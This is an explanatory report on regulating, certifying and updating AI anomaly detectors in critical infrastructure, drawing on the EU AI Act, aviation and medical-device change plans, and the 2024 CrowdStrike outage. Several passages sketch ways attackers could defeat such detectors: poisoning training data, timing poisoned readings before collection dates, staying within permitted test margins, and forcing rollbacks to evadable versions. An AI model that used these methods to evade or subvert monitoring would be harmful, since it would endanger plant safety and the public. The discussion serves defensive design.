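Most of the EU AI Act's technical requirements apply only to AI systems it classifies as "high-risk". Before such a system enters service, its provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. For critical infrastructure, the provider can do this itself, without an outside body.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the current user keeps using the modified system. For a system that continues to learn in service, changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the provider must also have assessed these changes during the conformity assessment.

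The Act therefore allows a process to be approved but doesn't specify how precisely the provider must describe future changes. A provider can't list the parameters that next year's training will produce, but it could specify the training procedure and promise to keep detection on a fixed set of attacks above 90% and the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. A promise to "adapt to new threats" would give an assessor almost no information and seems unlikely to qualify.

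Article 15 of the EU AI Act adds requirements relevant to several known weaknesses of adaptive detectors. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their life, and their instructions must state their accuracy. Providers of systems that keep learning after deployment must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, which could happen when a detector trains on its own outputs. Where appropriate, providers also need measures against data poisoning. The article sets no numerical limits. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

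Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but most don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Partly because of this delay, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

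The postponement gives operators a reason to leave old models alone. Systems already in service by the relevant date need not meet the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other operators, a major retraining could end the exemption. The exception for planned learning may not help them, because it covers changes planned at the conformity assessment, and old systems never had one. An operator might therefore keep an outdated detector to avoid the paperwork.

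### Whether a security detector is high-risk

Many detectors will fall outside these requirements. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI intended as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the operator must also be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate directive, so the same detector could be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another.

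The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of which AI systems are high-risk. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, but a system that monitors grid communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions is not, because it serves only cybersecurity and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid.

The Commission's examples for anomaly detection in grid data are harder to apply. It treats one system as high-risk because the system monitors the data and supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes another system, which flags anomalies in the same kind of data for an operator to check, because that system only gives the operator more information for the decision. The difference may depend on how critical the decision is, but a system that detects attacks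 on a power plant could fit either description.

Applied to three hypothetical detectors at a designated waterworks, the draft examples suggest the following.

| Detector | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches network traffic for intrusions and alerts security staff | No | Cybersecurity only, with no part in control |
| Searches pressure readings for signs of a dangerous fault | Yes | Intended to protect people or property |
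| Searches pressure readings for attacks and closes a valve | Unclear | Cybersecurity purpose, but a malfunction could cause harm |

The third case is unclear because the amended definition of a safety component in Regulation 2026/1744 has two alternative tests. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. A detector that closes the wrong valve could meet the second test despite the recital on cybersecurity, because a recital helps courts interpret the law but can't override its articles.

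The first test depends on the provider's stated purpose. A vendor could sell one model as a cybersecurity product and an almost identical one as protection against equipment faults, and only the second would clearly be high-risk. A product meant to find both faults and attacks isn't "solely" for cybersecurity.

These examples may still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The final version was expected by the end of 2026, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. The draft also predates the amended definition.

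AI products can also count as high-risk when they are components of goods that EU safety law already covers. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier document in which the Commission took this view of AI cybersecurity components in wireless equipment. A detector built into a wireless gateway might therefore face stricter rules than the same software on a server.

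A detector outside the high-risk category may still need certification. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, lists intrusion detection and prevention systems among the important products that need an outside conformity assessment. That law concerns the security of the product, such as how the vendor handles vulnerabilities, so a detector could comply with it and still lose the ability to detect an old attack after an update.

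### Aviation's distinction between learned and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. Learned AI is trained before it enters service and stays fixed during operation, while learning AI continues to change. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, takes a similar approach in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers models trained offline and frozen at approval.

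Distinguishing between learning offline and learning in operation doesn't prevent improvement, because engineers can collect data from flights, train a new model on the ground and submit it as a change to the aircraft. Every aircraft with that version then has the same model. If each of 200 aircraft learned separately, the regulator would soon face 200 models that nobody had tested. A vendor with detectors at 200 substations would have the same problem if each detector learned separately.

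EASA also expects developers to define the conditions in which a model is meant to operate, so that they can test whether its data cover those conditions. For a model that recognises runways in camera images, these might include visibility, approach angle and time of day, and engineers can collect images for each. They can also list the conditions of a plant's normal operation, such as seasons, pump combinations and maintenance states, and collect data for those. But they can't list everything an attacker might do, and an attacker has good reason to choose something outside the list.

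### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulation goes further towards approving a process. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

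1. **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer lists specific changes that it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
2. **A modification protocol.** It explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results the new version must achieve.
3. **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

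If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change that the plan doesn't cover may need a new application, and the device has to stay within its intended use. The FDA's guidance allows automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals, but the manufacturer has to justify them in the same way. So the agency hasn't ruled out devices that learn while in use, though a convincing plan is much easier to write for a few tested releases.

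Suppose a hospital device detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on a new scanner's images if the new version finds at least 95% of bleeds in a protected test set and loses no more than one percentage point on the old scanners. The FDA can judge this plan before the new images exist because bleeds on the new scanner will probably resemble those on the old ones, and patients don't change their symptoms in response to the device.

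### What would carry over to a detector facing an opponent

Aviation's practice of certifying fixed software versions would work well for security models in critical infrastructure. If a detector doesn't change after deployment, engineers can test the exact version they install and investigate what it missed, whether the cause was an accident or an attack. The FDA's written limits on change would also be useful. A waterworks could approve monthly retraining on verified normal readings, provided the sensors and alert rules stay the same, and require a full review for any other change.

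The acceptance tests would transfer only in part. They can show that an update still catches known attacks and doesn't raise too many false alarms on recorded data, but not that it will catch the next attack, which the attacker may have designed after studying the approved version. Meeting a 95% pass mark on a fixed test set is therefore weaker evidence of future performance for a detector than for the brain-scan device, even if the score is calculated the same way.

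A detailed public plan could also help an attacker by revealing when updates occur, which data the detector learns from and how far performance can drop before an update fails the tests. An attacker could poison readings just before a known collection date, or keep each harmful change within the permitted margin. Operators and regulators should therefore see the full plan, but the test attacks and exact dates should not be made public. The vendor shouldn't see the regulator's test attacks either, because it may train the model to pass them.

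If 500 plants use the same approved detector, an attacker who finds a way past it can use that method at all of them. This drawback of identical versions matters less in medicine and aviation. Letting each plant's detector learn separately would make the detectors differ, but nobody would know how well most of them worked. For a large vendor, a few separately tested versions might be a reasonable compromise.

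After a new attack appears, waiting six weeks for approval could be more dangerous than installing an imperfect update. For such emergencies, a plan could permit operators to add a separate rule or model at short notice, provided it only raises extra alerts and the approved detector keeps running. This keeps every existing detection but can add false alarms, so the plan should cap them and set a date by which the addition must pass a full review or be switched off.

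A hospital can usually return to its previous software if an update fails, but returning to an older attack detector is riskier because an attacker may already know how to evade it. An attacker might also send strange but harmless traffic to make the site switch back. Sites still need the fallback that CISA and its partners recommend, but staff should treat an unexplained switch to it as a possible attack.

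### Detectors that raise alerts and detectors that act

The amount of evidence an assessor should demand depends on what the detector can do. Some detectors only alert a person, while others can block network traffic, stop a command or change the process directly.

The hypothetical waterworks detector, with its false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would raise about 1,050 false alarms a year. If it only raises alerts, handling them would take staff about half an hour a day. If it blocks a command each time, and one in 1,000 wrongly blocked commands is essential to safety, it would cause about one dangerous event a year. An update that raised the false-alarm rate to 2% would increase that to about 21 a year. The same update would overwhelm staff at a site that uses only alerts, but they could ignore the alarms or turn the detector off before it did physical harm.

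Alert-only detectors can still contribute to accidents. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment without it. Human approval can also become a formality, since an operator who gets 58 requests a day to block a command, nearly all of which look alike, may start approving them without checking.

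A detector that can intervene in the system also gives attackers a new way to disrupt it. By imitating the start of an attack, they might make the detector cut off a legitimate controller or close a valve. They could get the same result without imitating an attack by poisoning the training data so that the detector learns to classify a normal command as malicious.

Wrong actions during normal operation are easier to test for than missed attacks, because normal data are plentiful. If a new version takes no action in 300,000 independent decisions on normal data, engineers can state with 95% confidence that it acts wrongly less than once in 100,000 such decisions. At one decision every 30 seconds, the test needs at least 104 days of archived readings. No plant could collect 300,000 real attacks to test for missed attacks in the same way. An assessor could therefore certify that a detector seldom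 interferes with normal operation without certifying that it catches attacks.

Engineers can also put a simple, fixed program between the detector and the equipment, which limits the damage without such thorough testing of every version. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance and use it to keep complex software within safe limits. At a waterworks, the fixed program might let the detector close a valve only when the pressure is low enough, only once an hour and never during an emergency shutdown. It would pass every emergency stop command whatever the detector reported.

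The assessor then examines the fixed program, assuming the detector could output anything, including whatever an attacker would choose. If the plant stays safe under that assumption, no update to the detector can make it unsafe through this connection. The operator can therefore change the detector much more often, because the safety approval no longer depends on its parameters. However, the limits will sometimes block a useful response. If stopping an attack requires closing two valves within a minute, a program that allows only one closure an hour would prevent it, so engineers have to consider both accidents and attacks when choosing the limits.

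## How detectors are updated in practice

Critical infrastructure operators probably make little use of continual learning, but the evidence is indirect. Published surveys report how many operators use AI for security, but not how they update it. Suppliers' documents describe updates in more detail but can't show how common each arrangement is.

### How many operators use learned detectors

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who work on protecting these systems about why plants don't commonly use AI to detect attacks. The barriers they identified include limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. The sample is too small to provide reliable percentages.

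Two surveys from 2026 suggest that a sizeable minority use it. Nozomi Networks' press release *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises research that Nozomi, a supplier of OT security products, helped to sponsor. The 8% figure includes only organisations that have deployed AI for several security functions. For network monitoring and anomaly detection alone, the figure is 31.5%. The press release gives no sample size.

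*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 700 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. A third said they were deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages, and threat and anomaly detection was the most common investment, at 42%. If the 42% is a share of that third, it is about 14% of all respondents. Some of these tools may not learn at all, because the question covered automation as well as AI.

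Research papers give a misleading impression of what companies run. *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) reports interviews with industrial staff about anomalies in running systems, not specifically about attacks. Every participant used hand-written rules, and only two companies had developed their own AI. Yet 80% of the industry papers the researchers found from the previous three years used self-developed AI.

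### What "learning" means in commercial products

A supplier can describe a product as "learning" when it works in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | How the detector changes after installation | What happens to older knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Learning period, then fixed | Staff approve new items or restart learning | It stays until staff delete it |
| Rolling baseline | Recent activity continuously replaces older activity | It expires by design |
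| Continual learning | Training on each new dataset changes the model's parameters | A method such as replay tries to preserve it |

Nozomi Networks' *Guardian Administrator Guide* (2026) describes a network sensor of the first kind. In learning mode, the sensor records which devices communicate, over which connections and with which commands. It can also learn how process variables behave. In protection mode, it alerts staff when activity departs from this baseline. Staff can switch modes manually or let the sensor switch each device and network segment after a set period, so that stable parts of the network enter protection mode first.

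When something new appears in protection mode, the sensor marks it as not learned. An operator can then delete it or add it to the baseline. Adding it is an update, and the guide's procedure doesn't include a test on known attacks first. But this has a much narrower effect than retraining a neural network, because approving one connection between two controllers shouldn't change how the sensor treats other connections.

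For the same reason, a list of permitted devices and connections doesn't suffer from catastrophic forgetting, so some products may lack continual learning because they don't need it. Such lists have other weaknesses, since the learning period used to build them can include an intruder's activity or miss a pump that runs only in August.

The name of Guardian's default setting, "Adaptive Learning", can mislead buyers because it refers to how broadly the sensor compares devices, not to continual retraining of a model. The setting compares new activity with a baseline for the whole site, while "Strict" keeps a separate baseline for each device. Nozomi Networks' *Security Control Panel* gives the example of an alert when a device comes from a manufacturer not previously seen on the network. Adding a device similar to existing ones raises no alert under the adaptive setting, so staff don't have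 to approve every replacement, but an intruder's device could pass unnoticed if it looks similar enough.

CrowdStrike, which protects office computers and servers, includes its machine-learning models in each release of the software installed on customers' machines, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company uses recent threat data to improve the models, but the ones on customers' machines do not change between releases, even though the product as a whole changes often.

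Two suppliers are too few to represent the market. There seems to be no public count of plants whose detectors use a rolling baseline, or of those whose detectors use replay or another continual-learning method. A survey could provide these counts by asking what changes in the detector after installation, who approves the change and whether the old version remains available.

### A controlled release, step by step

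Suppose a vendor supplies the same anomaly detector to 50 waterworks, and at each one it scores a set of readings every 30 seconds. The table shows how the vendor could release a retrained version. The delays are illustrative estimates, since even CrowdStrike's account of its staged releases doesn't include the length of each stage.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
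| Collect and check data | Wrong units, missing sensors, obvious labelling errors | An undetected intruder's readings labelled as normal | 3 weeks, mostly waiting for labels |
| Train a candidate | Failed training, poor validation scores | Weaknesses that the validation data don't reveal | 1 day |
| Run it silently beside the current model | Missing inputs, slow processing, too many alarms | Attacks that don't happen during the trial | 2 weeks |
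| Compare flips and alert volume | Known attacks that the candidate no longer detects | Lost detection of attacks outside the test set | 2 days |
| Release to five sites | Conflicts with local equipment, alarms that staff can't handle | Faults that affect only other sites | 2 weeks |
| Release to all sites and watch | Rarer faults, sudden changes in alarm numbers | Attacks that nobody discovers | None before release |
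| Roll back if needed | Not a test, but it limits further harm | Attacks already missed | Minutes to hours |

The new model would reach most sites after about seven and a half weeks. That is acceptable for a plant that updates its detector a few times a year, but far too slow for an antivirus company responding to a new malware family.

#### Silent running

During the silent trial, the candidate receives the same readings as the current model, but its alarms don't trigger any action. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a site would get about 40 false alarms in two weeks. A candidate with twice that rate would produce about 81. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large unless the alarms come in clusters.

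The trial shows much less about missed attacks. If a site faces one attack a year, the chance of at least one during a two-week trial is about 4%. Running the candidate silently at all 50 sites would raise this to about 85%, but the vendor would learn something only if someone recognised the attack. To save time, analysts usually review only events on which the two models disagree, so they won't find attacks that both models miss.

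Engineers can do much of this comparison in a few hours by running the candidate on stored readings. The live trial also tests the real data feed and the load on the site's computers. Neither test shows what would happen if the candidate were allowed to act. If it would have blocked a command that the plant carried out, the later readings include the effects of that command.

Someone should also read the candidate's alarms during the trial. If the candidate detects an attack that the current model misses, waiting for the comparison to finish before responding would be a serious mistake.

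#### Comparing flips

The attacks in the test set limit how useful the list of negative flips is. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) notes that labelled OT attack datasets are scarce and that the commonly used ones, including SWaT, cover narrow scenarios.

Engineers also need to check whether the update is worthwhile. *Where Does Detection Fail?* warns that a diagnostic recommendation can delay a necessary update to the normal reference or trigger an unnecessary one, and advises a controlled comparison before any operational change. For example, engineers could test the old and new references with the same model and rule for setting the threshold, so that any difference in results comes from the reference.

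#### Pilot sites and rollback

If five of the 50 waterworks have an old controller that can't run the new model, five randomly chosen pilot sites have only a 42% chance of including at least one of them. The vendor should therefore choose sites with different equipment instead of simply taking the five most willing customers.

Some systems have too few similar sites for a pilot. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint said there could be just 12 of a given system in the world (Alspach, 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*). An operator with unique equipment may have to rely on the silent trial and a simulator.

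For a quick rollback, each site needs a local copy of the old model, its threshold and the program that prepares its inputs. After switching back, engineers should run the old model on all readings since the update, which may reveal attacks that the new model missed.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that put more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update was a content file with new detection rules, not a retrained model. CrowdStrike uses such files to respond to new threats without changing the software on customers' machines. In its report, the company describes these rules as separate from its AI detection.

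The fault had existed since February, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. The type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Tests didn't reveal the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value for the last input, so the software never had to read it. The first rules CrowdStrike released also accepted any value for that input and worked normally.

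One of the rules released in July required a specific value for the 21st input. A checking program approved the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the 21st value didn't exist, so the software read invalid memory when it looked for it. Because this code ran in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. By 29 July, the number of the affected product's Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

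CrowdStrike's response included several of the steps in a controlled release. It now tests every new rule. Previously, it relied partly on tests of the first rule of each type. It releases new rules to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, gathering data at each stage before continuing. It can roll back a rule if problems appear, and customers can choose where and when to install updates.

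Much of this applies to learned detectors. If an update uses something that earlier ones didn't, such as a new sensor, their success is weak evidence that it is safe. Engineers also have to test the model with the software that will run it, since a separate checking program can be built on the same wrong assumptions as the model. Releasing an update to a small group of machines first limits the damage from any fault that appears quickly. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

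Rolling back a faulty update may require a site visit, because a computer in a reboot loop may not run long enough to download a corrected file. At an unstaffed pumping station, that could take hours. Running the detector on a separate computer that receives only a copy of the plant's data would let the plant keep operating if the detector crashed.

Staged release is much less effective against security regressions, because a model that has stopped detecting an attack can appear to work normally for months, whereas a crash is obvious within minutes. CrowdStrike says that staged release limits the impact of problems such as crashes, surges in false alarms and poor performance, but doesn't mention missed attacks.

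A formal proof that CrowdStrike's new rules would catch every intended attack wouldn't have prevented the outage either, because the surrounding software would still have crashed. For an operator, an update that stops computers working may be a more immediate worry than one that slightly lowers the detection rate.

### Other explanations for low adoption

#### False alarms and the gap between research and operations

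Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators seldom used machine-learning anomaly detectors despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. They also argued that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other applications. A shopping site loses little by recommending the wrong book, but every false alarm takes an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

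Normal network traffic also varies greatly, and researchers lack realistic data for testing detectors. Even a correct anomaly alert may indicate only that some traffic is unusual, so the analyst must work out what happened and whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Almost all these difficulties affect static models as much as models that update themselves.

Later evidence supports several of their points. In the interviews about runtime anomalies, three participants said false alarms had led them to ignore email alerts. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes timing-based detectors that raise false alarms when a plant adopts wireless networks, because harmless variation in packet timing looks like an attack. Fung and colleagues found that practitioners often struggle more with what follows detection,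 such as diagnosing an alarm, than with detection itself. A better update method would do little to help staff who can't diagnose their alarms.

#### Visibility, funding and basic security

Many operators lack the data any detector needs. In the SANS survey, only 13% of respondents claimed full visibility of their office and industrial networks across all stages of an attack. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that dedicated industrial detection platforms found 38% of incidents, more than any other method. However, 43% of respondents named budget as the main barrier to expanding them. These platforms may use rules, learned models or both, so the 38% doesn't measure how well learned detectors work.

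The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. The industry group makes 18 recommendations on basic security, AI-enabled defences and keeping services running during disruption. They include better funding for operators with few resources and protection for old systems that can't be patched, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). In the same article, the security consultant John Strand calls the advice excellent but 15 to 20 years late. He argues that replacing or even isolating old equipment without interrupting essential services is harder than such reports suggest.

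Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, also treats visibility as the first priority. He says organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, against an industry average of 42. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT monitoring. Monitoring may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that can afford good monitoring may also have more staff to respond. He also says industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving their monitoring. He mainly means AI that helps run plants, so this is consistent with low use of AI to detect attacks.

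CSET, a Georgetown University research centre with less to gain commercially, also found in its workshop report *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that differences in resources between operators strongly affect their prospects of adopting AI. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the devices affected by recent attacks on hundreds of US water systems were unnecessarily connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and weren't separated from other networks. A small waterworks with such basic problems should fix them before buying a learned detector.

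#### How much hesitation is left to explain

Cost, poor visibility and false alarms could explain most of the hesitation about learned detectors in general. A site that doesn't record its industrial network traffic can't use any network detector, with or without a guarantee. Static models face most of the same barriers, though operators should have been much readier to adopt them if missing guarantees about updates were the main obstacle.

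These explanations are less convincing for operators who have a working detector but don't let it update itself. They have already paid for it and have the data it needs, so fear of what an update might break could matter more. It's also possible that the current baseline works well enough, or that the product doesn't offer automatic updates.

Low trust in vendors is harder to classify. An operator might distrust a vendor because of poor support or exaggerated advertising, which no proof about model updates would fix. Another might want evidence that the next version will still catch known attacks, which is close to asking for a guarantee. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model works, so practitioners may be persuaded more by practical experience than by a proof.

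In the Nozomi-sponsored survey, about 70% of respondents thought the benefits of AI in industrial cybersecurity outweighed its risks. Of that group, 49%, or about a third of all respondents, still saw material risks in areas such as reliability, data integrity and model manipulation. The published results don't show how many of them would accept automatic updates if a vendor could guarantee a minimum detection rate.
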